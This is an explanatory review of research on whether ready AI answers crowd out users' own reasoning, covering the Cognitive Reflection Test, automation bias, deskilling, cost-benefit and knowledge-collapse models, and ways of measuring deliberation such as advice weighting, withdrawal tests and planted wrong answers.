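# Do AI answers crowd out users' own deliberation? The evidence and how it is measured

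## What it means for an answer to crowd out thinking

AI chatbots answer questions in seconds, including many that users could have worked out themselves. Psychologists, education researchers and computer scientists study whether people who receive a ready answer still reason about the question, check the answer, or reconsider what they believed. This work draws on older research on reasoning, on memory aids such as notes and reminders, and on pilots and doctors who work with automated equipment. It also matters to AI safety, because some methods for controlling AI systems depend on people judging the systems' output.

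A puzzle from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a three-question test of reasoning, shows the kind of thinking that an answer might crowd out. If five machines need five minutes to make five widgets, how long do 100 machines need to make 100 widgets? The answer is five minutes, because each machine takes five minutes to make one widget and all 100 work at the same time. Many people think of 100 almost at once because it completes the pattern. The difficulty lies in doubting that first answer long enough to do the simple arithmetic.

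Suppose a chatbot answers first. The person pastes in the puzzle, reads "5 minutes" with a sentence of explanation, and copies down the correct answer, all in ten seconds. Nobody can tell from the answer sheet whether the person followed the explanation or could solve a similar puzzle tomorrow. If the chatbot had said "100 minutes" with an equally smooth explanation, the person might have copied that too. Shaw and Nave (2026) ran experiments of this kind in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, using reworded puzzles from a longer version of the test. Their participants' accuracy rose and fell with the chatbot's.

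### Intuition, deliberation and reflection

In *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, Frederick (2005) based the Cognitive Reflection Test on dual-process theory, which divides thinking into two kinds. System 1 thinking is quick and effortless, like recognizing a teacher's face. System 2 thinking is slow and takes concentration, like finding the square root of 19,163 without a calculator. In a common version of the theory, people begin with a System 1 answer and only sometimes go on to correct it. Ball and Richardson (2025) explain in *Metareasoning* that a low "feeling of rightness" about the first answer makes people go on, while those who feel sure stop there.

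Many do stop. Of the 3,428 people who took Frederick's test, most of them American undergraduates, 17 percent got all three questions right and 33 percent got none. *Cognitive Reflection Test* (Brañas-Garza, Kujal and Lenkei, 2015) pooled 118 later studies with 44,558 participants and found similar results, with 18 percent getting everything right and 38 percent getting nothing right. Paying people for correct answers made no difference. Frederick also found that the errors do not feel wrong to the people who make them. In another of his questions, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. People who gave the tempting answer for the ball, 10 cents, guessed that 92 percent of others would solve the problem, while those who gave the correct answer, 5 cents, guessed 62 percent.

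A correct answer is weak evidence that someone deliberated. In *Slower is not always better*, Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017) timed 391 students on the Cognitive Reflection Test and found only a weak correlation between time spent and accuracy. Someone who struggles with arithmetic may think for a long time and still get a problem wrong, while someone good at it may see the answer immediately. In *Tell Us What You Really Think*, Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023) recorded people thinking aloud as they took a version of the test without mathematics. In one question, you pass the person in second place in a race and have to say what place you are in now. The tempting answer is first, but the correct answer is second. Most correct answers involved reflection and most of the tempting wrong ones did not, but between 19 and 31 percent of responses didn't fit this pattern. Correct answers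 on the mathematical version are even weaker evidence of reflection, since 77 percent of them began with the correct answer in an earlier study that Byrd and colleagues cite. An experiment that reports only accuracy with and without AI therefore can't show how much people deliberated.

Deliberation is effortful thinking about a question, which includes generating reasons, weighing them and checking the result. Reflection is narrower. Byrd and colleagues call thinking reflective when a person reconsiders their first response instead of accepting it, and is conscious enough of the reasoning to put some of it into words. Belief revision means changing an answer, or one's confidence in it, after new information, with or without deliberation. Someone who answers 100 to a puzzle, sees that a chatbot answered 5 and crosses out the 100 has revised a belief, whether they worked through the puzzle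 again or changed their answer only because the chatbot disagreed.

Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. The 10-cent group was confident that the problem was easy, which suggests how calibration can fail. Judgment suspension means declining to answer, or saying "I don't know", when one does not know enough.

### Crowding out as a comparison

Crowding out is the deliberation that a person would have done without the AI answer and does not do with it. For one person and one question:

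crowding out = deliberation without the AI answer − deliberation with the AI answer

Crowding out can be expressed crudely in seconds of effortful thought. Maria would think about the widgets problem for 80 seconds on her own, but with the chatbot's answer in front of her she thinks for 15, so the crowding out is 65 seconds. Tom, on his own, would write 100 after 5 seconds. With the chatbot, he spends 5 seconds reading and writes 5. He accepts the answer uncritically, but the crowding out is zero because he wouldn't have deliberated anyway. Crowding out can also be negative. Ines expects 100, is puzzled to read 5, and spends two minutes finding out why, which she would not have done alone. Shaw and Nave likewise expect an AI answer that violates a person's expectations to prompt more deliberation.

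No one can observe both terms of the subtraction, because Maria either sees the answer or does not. Imbens and Rubin (2010), in *Causal Inference*, make the general point that the outcome of the action not taken cannot be observed. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Testing Maria twice on the same puzzle does not solve it, since she knows the trick by the second attempt. Familiarity is a problem even on a first attempt. Haigh (2016), in *Has the Standard Cognitive Reflection Test Become a Victim of Its Own Success?*, found that over half of 142 online volunteers had already seen at least one of the test's questions.

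Researchers estimate average crowding out by randomly assigning who gets a chatbot and comparing how much the two groups deliberate on average. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average beforehand in ability, motivation and everything else. Comparing people who choose to use a chatbot with people who do not would be misleading. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants who enjoy effortful thinking consulted the chatbot less often, so a gap in deliberation between users and non-users would partly reflect that existing difference.

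Even in a randomized experiment, an average can hide opposite effects, so a group of people like Maria and Ines could show no crowding out at all. These experiments also usually randomize access to a chatbot, while participants decide whether to consult it. The comparison then measures the effect of offering the tool, which may be smaller than the effect on the people who use it.

### Offloading, surrender, automation bias and loss of skill

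Researchers use several neighboring terms, and a finding about one often gets cited as if it concerned another.

Cognitive offloading is using an outside aid, such as a shopping list or an alarm, to reduce the mental work a task needs. People weigh the benefits and drawbacks of offloading to some extent. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* reports that they rely more on their own memory when the aid becomes slower or more laborious to use. But *Get the unbalance right* cites evidence that people tend to offload more than they need to. Offloading is not harmful in itself. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), in its account of research on education, says the effect depends on whether students hand over the work that the exercise is meant to train. A student who asks a chatbot for the full solution to a problem loses most of the practice they would still get by asking only how to approach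 it.

Cognitive surrender is Shaw and Nave's term for adopting an AI answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They distinguish it from offloading, in which a person keeps reasoning and uses the machine's contribution. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) applies this distinction to mathematics lessons. A calculator does the arithmetic while the student still handles the structure of the problem, whereas a chatbot can supply the structure as well. But the distinction depends more on how a tool is used than on which tool it is, since a student can ask a chatbot only for the product of two numbers. Scrutiny also comes in degrees, so it will sometimes be hard to say whether a user offloaded or surrendered.

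Automation bias, an older concept, is the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to contrary evidence. Researchers first studied it in aviation and healthcare. The formal definition, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes in a discussion of hiring software, covers two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation, for example by changing a correct answer of 5 to 100 because the chatbot gave 100. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as when a programmer ships a faulty program after an automatic checker passed it. Both errors require the machine to fail, but surrender can also occur when the machine is right, because a person can adopt a correct answer without any scrutiny.

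Many papers on chatbots use the term "overreliance", which overlaps with automation bias. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) use it to mean accepting wrong outputs or delegating decisions that users should make themselves. They stress that overreliance is a behavior, whereas trust is an attitude. A hurried user, for example, may rely on a system without trusting it much. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* makes a similar distinction and treats as a separate question whether students notice how much the AI has influenced their decisions.

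Deskilling is a decline in what a person can do without help, so one careless acceptance of an AI answer does not amount to it. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish overreliance on a particular occasion from overdependence, a lasting habit of substituting the machine's output for one's own judgment, and note that each can occur without the other. A doctor may follow one bad recommendation and remain an excellent diagnostician, or follow only good ones for years and lose the ability to manage without them. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* suggests that the two might be connected because a fluent recommendation reduces the effort clinicians need to reach an interpretation and makes them more likely to accept it uncritically. Showing that this proposed mechanism erodes skill would take a different kind of evidence.

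### Three time scales

A ready answer can have effects during the task, within minutes or days of it, or over months and years. During the task, the issue is whether the person deliberates about the question at hand. In the following minutes or days, the issue is whether they remember the material, can solve a similar problem alone, or reach for the aid again. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* reports that offloading improved performance during the task but weakened memory afterward. Habits can also start to form this early. People who were free to offload on earlier occasions offload more later, according to the research that *Get the unbalance right* reviews. Over months and years, the issue is skill and the inclination to think a problem through at all.

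An effect on one time scale does not establish an effect on another. A person may skip the reasoning on 20 puzzles in an afternoon and lose nothing lasting. Shaw and Nave say that their experiments cover a single set of encounters with a chatbot and leave open whether people grow more or less trusting with practice. The effects may accumulate, because people need some skill of their own to notice a machine's mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a possible loop in which dependence weakens a user's ability to judge how far to trust the system, which then deepens the dependence. Only studies that follow people for long periods can show whether this loop exists.

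### When deferring is sensible

All this evidence is hard to interpret mainly because accepting an answer without much thought is often the right thing to do. Few people verify the tide tables they use, for example. Shaw and Nave say that surrender "is not inherently irrational", and that deferring to a statistically superior system may even be optimal.

Suppose an AI system answers 95 of 100 questions correctly. The accuracy a person would reach by accepting every answer is called the deference baseline, and here it is 95%. Another person checks every answer, corrects three of the five errors, but wrongly overturns six of the 95 correct answers, and so scores 92%. Checking improves accuracy only when it fixes more errors than it introduces, which becomes harder as the system gets better. Research on older decision aids fits this example. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* summarizes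 the general finding that a person with an aid usually performs between the person alone and the aid alone. Even with a highly reliable aid, people typically do worse than the aid would by itself, partly because some of them trust it too little.

A drop in deliberation therefore needs a further argument before it counts as a harm. The simplest is that the answer was wrong and the person could have found that out. Another is that the thinking was the purpose of the task, as in school, so the person loses something even when the answer is correct. A third concerns questions with no agreed standard of correctness, such as whether to leave a job or a marriage. The case for deference rests on a track record, and it is hard to see what a track record would be for such questions.

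Loss of skill needs the same scrutiny. Few people regret losing the mental arithmetic that calculators replaced because, as Ibrahim and colleagues explain, the tool is highly reliable, the skill is narrow, and errors usually do little harm. They think chatbots differ because they are not yet reliable across the many fields in which people use them, and because people use the abilities at risk, such as critical reasoning, everywhere else. The first reason weakens as AI systems improve, but the second still holds.

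### Where human judgment enters AI alignment

Lost deliberation also matters when other people rely on someone's judgment as an independent check. Two practices in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend) depend on such judgments.

Scalable oversight covers methods meant to let people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A system may write a program or a proof that nobody could check unaided in a reasonable time, so developers give the human judge help, such as another AI system that points out flaws or two systems that argue opposite sides. The judge weighs this material and decides whether the work is sound, and developers can use that decision to train the system or to settle whether to rely on its work. A judge who adopts the assistant's conclusion without weighing it adds nothing to what the assistant supplied, so experiments with human judges need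 the deference baseline for comparison.

Preference learning trains an AI system on people's choices or ratings, which developers take as evidence of what those people want. Typically, a rater reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one. Developers use many such picks to build a model that predicts which responses people will favor, then train the AI system to produce responses that score well on it. One rater may check the claims in both responses while another goes by which sounds more confident, but if both pick the same response, developers receive the same data.

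## Theories of why ready answers might or might not displace thinking

The simplest theory treats thinking as something people buy with effort. A person thinks about a question when the expected gain in accuracy is worth more than the effort:

value of a correct answer × (accuracy with thinking − accuracy without it) > cost of thinking

Suppose a correct answer is worth $1 to someone, and they would give up 10 cents to avoid the effort of thinking. Working alone, they would be right 30% of the time with a quick guess and 70% of the time after thinking. The extra 40 percentage points are worth 40 cents, so they think. If an AI system they believe is 90% accurate gives them an answer, checking it would raise their accuracy to 95%. That gain is worth 5 cents, less than the 10 cents of effort checking takes, so they don't check. They would check if a correct answer were worth more than $2.

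This reasoning is only as good as the person's belief about the AI. If the AI is right half the time on such questions, and the person would be right 70% of the time by thinking, then skipping the thinking saves effort worth 10 cents but loses accuracy worth 20 cents. Skipping it is then a mistake, though a sensible one given what the person believed.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) applied this cost-benefit framework from behavioral economics to AI advice. The paper treats the weighing as subconscious. The framework implies that people will check more if checking takes less effort. If an explanation cut the cost of that effort from 10 cents to 3, the 5-cent gain would make checking worthwhile.

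### Do people judge the costs correctly?

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, directly tested how people weigh using AI against doing a task themselves, in three experiments with 2,691 people. The tasks were simple, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medalist. When participants could choose, they used a chatbot on 47% of tasks, while a separate group asked how they would prefer to work chose AI for only 33%. Another group predicted that AI would save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance. On the easier tasks, AI made people about 10 seconds slower, largely because writing or pasting a prompt takes time.

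People also overestimated how much effort a task would take alone, though they accurately predicted how much it would take with AI. So they may well be weighing benefits against drawbacks, but using inaccurate estimates. The formula can then describe their choices correctly even though the choices are bad. However, anyone can do these tasks in under five minutes, and the errors might be smaller for tasks where AI saves an hour.

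### Feeling informed, losing patience and losing touch with one's abilities

Three other mechanisms could reduce thinking, and each makes a prediction that the cost-benefit account does not make on its own.

Clear, confident prose might give people a feeling of rightness, whatever its content, and so lower the threshold at which they feel they know enough and stop thinking. If so, people should check an answer less when it is rewritten more smoothly, even if they know that its accuracy and the effort of checking it have not changed. They should also become less willing to suspend judgment. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people given AI advice were less willing to suspend judgment, even when the advice was wrong and accuracy was rewarded. This does not by itself show a lower threshold, because someone who believes an AI is 90% accurate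 has a good reason to answer. A test would have to vary fluency while holding believed accuracy fixed.

Explanations could help separate this mechanism from the cost-benefit account. An explanation that makes errors easier to spot should lead to more checking if people respond mainly to how much effort checking takes, while a well-written explanation should lead to less checking if they respond mainly to fluency.

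Instant help might also shift a person's reference point for how long a task should take. After ten answers that arrived in five seconds each, a minute of work on the eleventh problem may feel unreasonably long. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) propose this explanation in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* for their finding that people gave up more readily once AI help ended. Unlike an explanation based on the temptation of a ready answer, this one predicts that impatience carries over to tasks with no AI available. It also predicts that a chatbot would do less damage if it gave the same answers after a minute's delay. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, students sped up on problems that a chatbot can solve, but not when someone supervised them, which counts against a general loss of patience. However, the supervised work was a placement test, which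 gives students strong reasons to persist and so could hide a modest shift.

Without practice, people might not know what they can do. Someone who always asks a chatbot for help with percentages gets no evidence about whether they could manage alone, and may come to assume that they couldn't. Unlike the other mechanisms, this one predicts that people will think more once they find out how well they do unaided, even if the AI, the stakes and the time available stay the same. Yu and colleagues found that people overestimated the effort of working alone, which fits this idea but doesn't show that lack of practice was the cause.

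In their last experiment, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to do two tasks with AI or alone, then let them choose whether to use AI on two easy tasks. People who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. The AI-first group was also more inclined to think that AI was faster. Either a shifted reference point or better self-knowledge among those who had just worked alone could explain this pattern. Because the experiment compared only these two starting conditions, it cannot show whether using AI raised later use or working alone lowered it.

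### How much effort does AI advice displace?

Economists have built the cost-benefit idea into models that allow for mistaken beliefs and changing effort. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) instead measure how often people classify a statement correctly when they see the AI's estimate of the chance that it is true, without modeling how people reason. They compare this accuracy with the deference baseline, the accuracy people would get by following the AI, which is 90% when a well-calibrated AI puts the chance at 90%. People should decide the cases in which they beat that baseline, and the AI should decide the rest.

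They applied the method to fact-checking, paying online participants for accuracy. Participants spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated as 50% likely to be true. Statements with confident AI ratings are also slightly easier for people, so this comparison may overstate the crowding out. A better estimate comes from randomly showing or withholding the AI's assessment. Showing it reduced the average time per statement from about 48 seconds to 45, and the share of statements for which people reported using outside sources from 69% to 63%. The reduction was largest where the AI's rating was confident, as the cost-benefit account predicts.

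Effort fell, but Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the accuracy of people's own information, before they combined it with the AI's, fell by only about 0.1 percentage points on average. It fell by 2.7 points on statements the AI rated as probably false. Most of the reduction in effort therefore looks like efficient delegation.

The participants' larger mistake was trusting themselves too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. People were right 68.9% of the time without AI estimates and 72.3% with them, but the AI alone, OpenAI's GPT-4o, was right 73.3% of the time. An update in August 2026 used the newer GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, which scored 86.4% alone. The model predicts that accuracy would fall to 83.0% if people saw its estimates and made every decision themselves. If cases were divided between people and the AI in the best way, accuracy would be 86.7%,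 so human judgment would add only 0.3 percentage points on this task.

### When well-informed people decide worse

AI advice can lower accuracy even when users know how accurate the AI is. Suppose the person from the earlier example, who gets 70% right by thinking alone, has an AI that they correctly believe is 65% accurate. Thinking as well as using the AI would raise their accuracy to 74%. The extra 9 points are worth 9 cents to them, less than the effort of thinking, which they value at 10 cents, so they accept the AI's answer. Their accuracy drops from 70% to 65%, but they are better off by their own reckoning because the value they get, net of effort, rises from 60 cents to 65 cents. An employer or a patient who cares only about the answer would be worse off.

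Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, work out when AI advice can worsen the decisions of a person with correct beliefs. In their model, people receive the advice and then choose how much more information to gather, at a cost that depends on how much uncertainty it removes. Advice can lower the average quality of the final decision when the world has three possible states, but never when it has only two, such as a statement being true or false.

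Their example is a doctor deciding on a treatment that helps severe cases a lot and mild cases a little, but harms patients with a third condition. Without advice, the doctor would order tests before deciding. Advice can make the doctor sure enough to skip the tests, even though they would have improved the decision. When there are more than two possible states, advice can draw attention away from a distinction that matters, whereas with two it can only make one more likely and the other less likely. Chen and colleagues also show that, where harm is possible, making advice more informative can first lower the quality of decisions and then raise it.

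Advice can also increase effort. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) describes an earlier model of people with limited attention in which AI predictions improve accuracy but can lead users to think harder. The basic formula allows for this, because a person who is 95% sure of an answer has little reason to check it, but if a usually reliable AI disagrees and their confidence drops to 50%, checking becomes worth the effort.

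### Losses that fall on other people

In all these models, the person who skips the thinking bears the consequences. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) consider the effect on everyone else. Their model is purely theoretical and has two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how a disease works, belongs to a community. Context-specific knowledge, such as a patient's symptoms, concerns one case. A good decision needs both, and they assume that knowledge of the case is worthless without the general knowledge to interpret it.

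When people make an effort to learn about their own case, they also add a little to the general stock. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug, for example, may post the solution online. Other people get nearly all the benefit of the post, so the programmer's main reason for the effort is to fix their own program. An AI that gives accurate, personalized advice weakens that reason. In the model, a person's precision about their own case is a sum:

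precision = prior knowledge + contribution of own effort + accuracy of AI advice

Each extra unit of precision improves a decision by less than the one before. The more precision the AI supplies, the less a person gains by adding effort, so people put in less. Each user still decides better at first. But general knowledge goes out of date, and when people put less effort into renewing it, the stock of it shrinks. Later users then have less to build on, so their own effort is less productive and they cut back further.

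How far the stock falls depends on how sharply people reduce their effort when the return to it falls. If a 1% fall in the return reduces effort by less than 4%, the stock usually settles at a lower but stable level. If it reduces effort by more than 4%, the stock can fall past a tipping point and decline to nothing, and sufficiently accurate AI makes that collapse inevitable. The 4% threshold comes from the model's equations and has no empirical basis. In both cases, beyond some level of accuracy, more accurate AI lowers long-run welfare. A summary by the MIT Stone Center describes the policy that follows from the model as a temporary moratorium on this kind of AI, then a permanent cap on its accuracy. Better sharing of human knowledge also helps in the model, and seems much easier to defend than deliberately making advice worse.

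Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, accept that the danger is credible but object that Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate how responsive effort is. They also question the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension of their model, where AI-generated knowledge keeps the stock of general knowledge from reaching zero. Their introduction mentions AI's role in designing new proteins, and the baseline model becomes less realistic as AI does more work of this kind.

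The best-known evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer each other's questions. The number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable platforms. But as Kallel and El Louadi point out, programmers may be doing the same reasoning in private chats and internal company pages, where researchers can't count it. They may also spend the time they save on harder problems. The mechanism fails if people systematically put that time into work that adds to public knowledge.

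### The case that offloading does little harm

The opposing view rests mainly on the possibility that ready answers can free people to think about other questions. People have limited time and attention, so they should spend both where their thinking adds most. Suppose someone has time to think hard about only one of two questions, and thinking would improve on the AI's answer by 2 percentage points on the first and 30 on the second. Handing the first question to the AI lets them work on the second. Someone who measured deliberation only on the first question would record crowding out and miss the gain on the second.

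The history of earlier tools offers some support for the view that ready answers need not displace thinking. Plato condemned writing because he thought people would rely on it instead of their own minds, yet few people now think literacy made humanity less intelligent. People had similar worries about calculators. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites two meta-analyses of classroom research, one of 79 studies (Hembree and Dessart, 1986) and one of 54 (Ellington, 2003), both of which found that calculator use improved students' operational and problem-solving skills.

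In a well-known 2011 study, Sparrow and colleagues reported that people remember information less well when they expect to be able to look it up. Parts of the study have repeatedly failed to replicate, including in the Social Sciences Replication Project, a large effort to repeat prominent experiments. These failures don't rule out an effect, since other experiments have found that relying on outside aids weakens memory, but they make the study poor evidence that search engines damage memory.

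Margondai and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 57 studies with over 400,000 older adults, which found a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment among those who used digital technology. This is an association, and it may arise because people whose minds are declining stop using computers. The finding is hard to reconcile with digital technology causing large, general cognitive damage, but it is weak evidence about any particular skill. Navigation may be an exception, because habitual GPS users had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years.

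### When the tool supplies the reasoning too

The calculator comparison is imperfect because a chatbot can work out how to set up a problem as well as do the arithmetic. A student with only a calculator will almost never get a word problem right without thinking about it, so thinking is still worthwhile. But if a chatbot's complete answer is 90% likely to be right, the student is back in the earlier example, where checking is worth 5 cents and costs 10. The cost-benefit account therefore predicts more crowding out from chatbots than from calculators, even among people who weigh effort against accuracy in the same way.

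GPS may be the closer comparison, since it gives the driver a complete route, which they only have to follow. But the evidence on GPS is correlational, and navigation is a much narrower ability than reasoning. Generative AI may differ from earlier tools because it takes over the composition of thought, though Margondai and colleagues regard this as a hypothesis with limited early support.

A chatbot can also supply conclusions on questions a calculator cannot answer. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, use the term "belief offloading" for having an AI system form and maintain one's beliefs, with effects on behavior and on other beliefs. An arithmetic error usually has little effect on a person's other beliefs, but someone who adopts a chatbot's view of whether a medicine is safe may use that view to judge doctors, news stories and friends' advice.

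Whether people put the effort they save into harder work is also less certain with chatbots than it was with calculators. A student who no longer had to do long division still had to learn algebra, because the calculator couldn't do it, but a chatbot often can. As AI systems get better at harder problems, people gain less from thinking about those problems themselves, so on the cost-benefit account, they have less reason to move their effort there. On simple tasks they may have little effort to move, since participants in Yu and colleagues' experiments saved so few seconds.

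## How researchers measure deliberation and its loss

Nobody can observe deliberation directly, so researchers infer how much people thought from what they answer, how they work, or what they can do afterward. Each measure can mislead, usually because two people who thought very differently can look the same on it.

### Planting wrong answers

In faulty-answer trials, researchers make the AI give a wrong answer, so anyone who copies it gets the question wrong. Shaw and Nave used hidden instructions to make a chatbot give either the correct answer to a puzzle or the tempting wrong one. When people consulted the chatbot, the researchers recorded whether they adopted its answer:

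override rate = consulted answers the person rejected ÷ all answers the person consulted

In the first experiment, people overrode 20% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones. The gap between the two rates is a better measure of deliberation than either rate alone, because someone who distrusts all chatbots would reject many wrong answers without checking any.

The override rate leaves out everyone who didn't consult the chatbot. Among those who did, it counts every answer that matches the chatbot's as adopted from it. If the chatbot answers 100 to the widgets problem, Tom counts as a follower even though he would have written 100 anyway. The planted error in these experiments was always the tempting answer, so some of the apparent followers would probably have made the same error on their own.

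A comparison with people who have no AI avoids both problems:

loss on faulty-answer trials = accuracy without AI − accuracy when the AI is wrong

Here the loss was 14 percentage points, while the gain on trials with a correct chatbot was 25 points. If those figures held at any error rate, access to the chatbot would raise average accuracy whenever it was right more than about 36% of the time. A loss on planted errors therefore shows how vulnerable people are to the chatbot's mistakes, but not whether the tool harms them overall.

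Accuracy also depends on whether people already know the puzzles. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) subtracts 0.167 points from a person's score on a four-question reasoning test for each question they had seen before. Even with random assignment, people who know the puzzles may make the whole sample look harder to mislead than it would be on new questions.

### Weighing advice against one's own answer

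When the answer is a number, researchers can ask for an estimate, show the AI's estimate, and ask again. The weight on advice is the share of the distance that the person moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a town has 20,000 inhabitants, sees an AI estimate of 30,000, and settles on 26,000. They moved 6,000 of a possible 10,000, so the weight they gave the AI's estimate is 0.6. Ignoring the estimate gives 0 and fully adopting it gives 1.

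A high weight can be the right one. If the person's errors and the AI's are independent, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the most accurate blend gives the AI this weight:

best weight = person's average squared error ÷ (person's average squared error + AI's average squared error)

If a person's estimates are typically off by 3,000 and the AI's by 1,000, the best weight to give the AI's estimate is 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 0.9. A person who chooses 0.6 looks more independent but will usually be less accurate.

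The measure is unreliable when the advice is close to the first guess. Someone who moves from 29,000 to 31,000 after seeing 30,000 gets a weight of 2, and the weight is undefined when the advice equals the first guess. Averages also hide differences between people, since a mean of 0.5 could come from everyone moving halfway to the AI's estimate or from half the people copying it and half ignoring it.

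For questions with right and wrong answers, the most common measure is the accuracy of the final decision. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this measure in 16 of the 22 studies they reviewed. But users who accept every AI answer will match the AI's accuracy, known as the deference baseline, so their accuracy can rise even if they have stopped deliberating entirely.

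Many recent studies therefore use two rates, which researchers call relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for both, which amount to the following:

correct acceptance = wrong first answers changed to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

correct rejection = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

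Suppose Omar starts out wrong and sees right advice 20 times, and switches in 15 of those cases (75%). He starts out right and sees wrong advice 10 times, and keeps his answer in 4 (40%). Someone who switched in 75% of disagreements regardless of the advice's quality would have rates of 75% and 25%, which add up to 100%. Omar's add up to 115%, so he can tell good advice from bad, but only slightly.

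Researchers can calculate these rates only if people answer before seeing the advice, and 20 of the 22 studies asked them to. That makes people think about the question first, which a ready answer might stop them from doing. The two rates can therefore show how well people judge advice once they have an answer of their own, but not whether they would have formed one without being asked. Correct rejection also becomes harder to measure as AI improves. If the AI makes five errors in 100 questions and the person initially gets three of those five right, the rate is based on only three cases.

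### Taking the AI away

In a withdrawal test, people work with or without AI for a while, and then everyone works unaided:

withdrawal loss = unaided score of the group that had no AI − unaided score of the group that had AI

As with crowding out, researchers need to assign participants to groups at random. The groups should also cover the same material. If AI users complete 30 practice problems while the others complete 20, the test compares different amounts of practice as well as different kinds.

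A low score on a withdrawal test may reflect lost patience rather than lost ability, since Liu and colleagues found that people gave up more readily once AI help ended. Recording which questions people skip helps separate the two. If former AI users skip more questions but do equally well on those they attempt, lost patience is the more likely explanation. Only a much later test can show a lasting decline in skill. No withdrawal test directly measures how much people thought while they still had the AI.

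### Declining to answer and knowing when one is right

Researchers measure judgment suspension as the share of questions on which people choose "I don't know". The payoffs determine what that choice means. In some conditions of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. For someone with a probability *p* of being right, the expected gain from answering, in cents, is:

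10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10

Answering is worthwhile only if *p* is above 50%. Without a penalty for wrong answers, people lose nothing by guessing, so researchers can learn little from a low rate of suspension about whether people recognize their own ignorance. A high rate may not reflect deliberation either, because answering "I don't know" is also the quickest way to get past a hard question.

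Measuring the behavior may change it. When the researchers asked for a confidence rating after each question, people without AI declined to answer 17% of the time, compared with 36% and 44% in the two earlier experiments. The next experiment dropped the ratings, and the figure rose to 32%. The researchers suspected that asking about confidence had encouraged guessing, although each experiment used a different sample.

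Confidence ratings are nevertheless needed to measure calibration. A simple version is:

overconfidence = average confidence − percentage of answers correct

A person who is 80% confident in each of ten answers and gets eight right has an overconfidence of zero, but they can't tell which two are wrong. Researchers can measure the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones by pairing each right answer with each wrong one and counting how often the right one received the higher confidence rating, with ties counting as half. This person scores 50%, the same as chance, while someone who was always more confident in their right answers than their wrong ones would score 100%. Users need this ability to decide which answers to check.

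A single confidence rating at the end of a test can't show whether people's confidence matches their accuracy on each question. Shaw and Nave used such a rating in their first two experiments and asked for confidence on each question only in the third. Planted errors also make calibration harder to judge. If a chatbot is wrong on half the questions in an experiment but rarely wrong in daily life, people who sensibly base their confidence on everyday experience will look overconfident.

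### Watching people work

All these measures infer thinking from answers or ratings. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) separate skepticism (recognizing that an answer may need checking) from verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). All 18 studies in their table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and only two examined skepticism. Blanchard et al. think traces of behavior, such as opening sources and revising answers, show more directly what happens before the decision.

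Response time is the easiest sign of deliberation to record. The difference in average time between people with and without AI gives a rough estimate, in seconds, of how much deliberation the AI crowds out. But people with a chatbot also spend time writing prompts and reading replies, so they can take longer while thinking less about the question.

For writing and programming, researchers can measure how much of the AI's draft the user keeps. Edit distance is the number of characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the final text. Dividing it by the length of the longer text gives a score from 0, for an unchanged copy, to 1. This score is an imperfect measure of deliberation, because a user may check every claim and change nothing, or reword every sentence without checking any of them.

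A click on a cited source is better evidence of checking, but it shows only an attempt. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish attempted from successful verification because a person may open the source and miss that it contradicts the answer. Checks that people do in their heads or on another device go unrecorded.

Byrd and colleagues had people think aloud as they worked on reasoning puzzles. This method reveals some of the reasons people consider, but it can miss thoughts that pass too quickly to put into words, and having to speak may make people reason more carefully than usual.

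Some researchers record brain activity with electrodes on the scalp, as Kosmyna and colleagues did with people writing essays. They compare the strength of electrical rhythms, or how closely signals from different parts of the scalp vary together. Neither measure is specific to deliberation, because a weaker signal might mean less reasoning, but also less typing, less searching of memory, or more practiced thinking.

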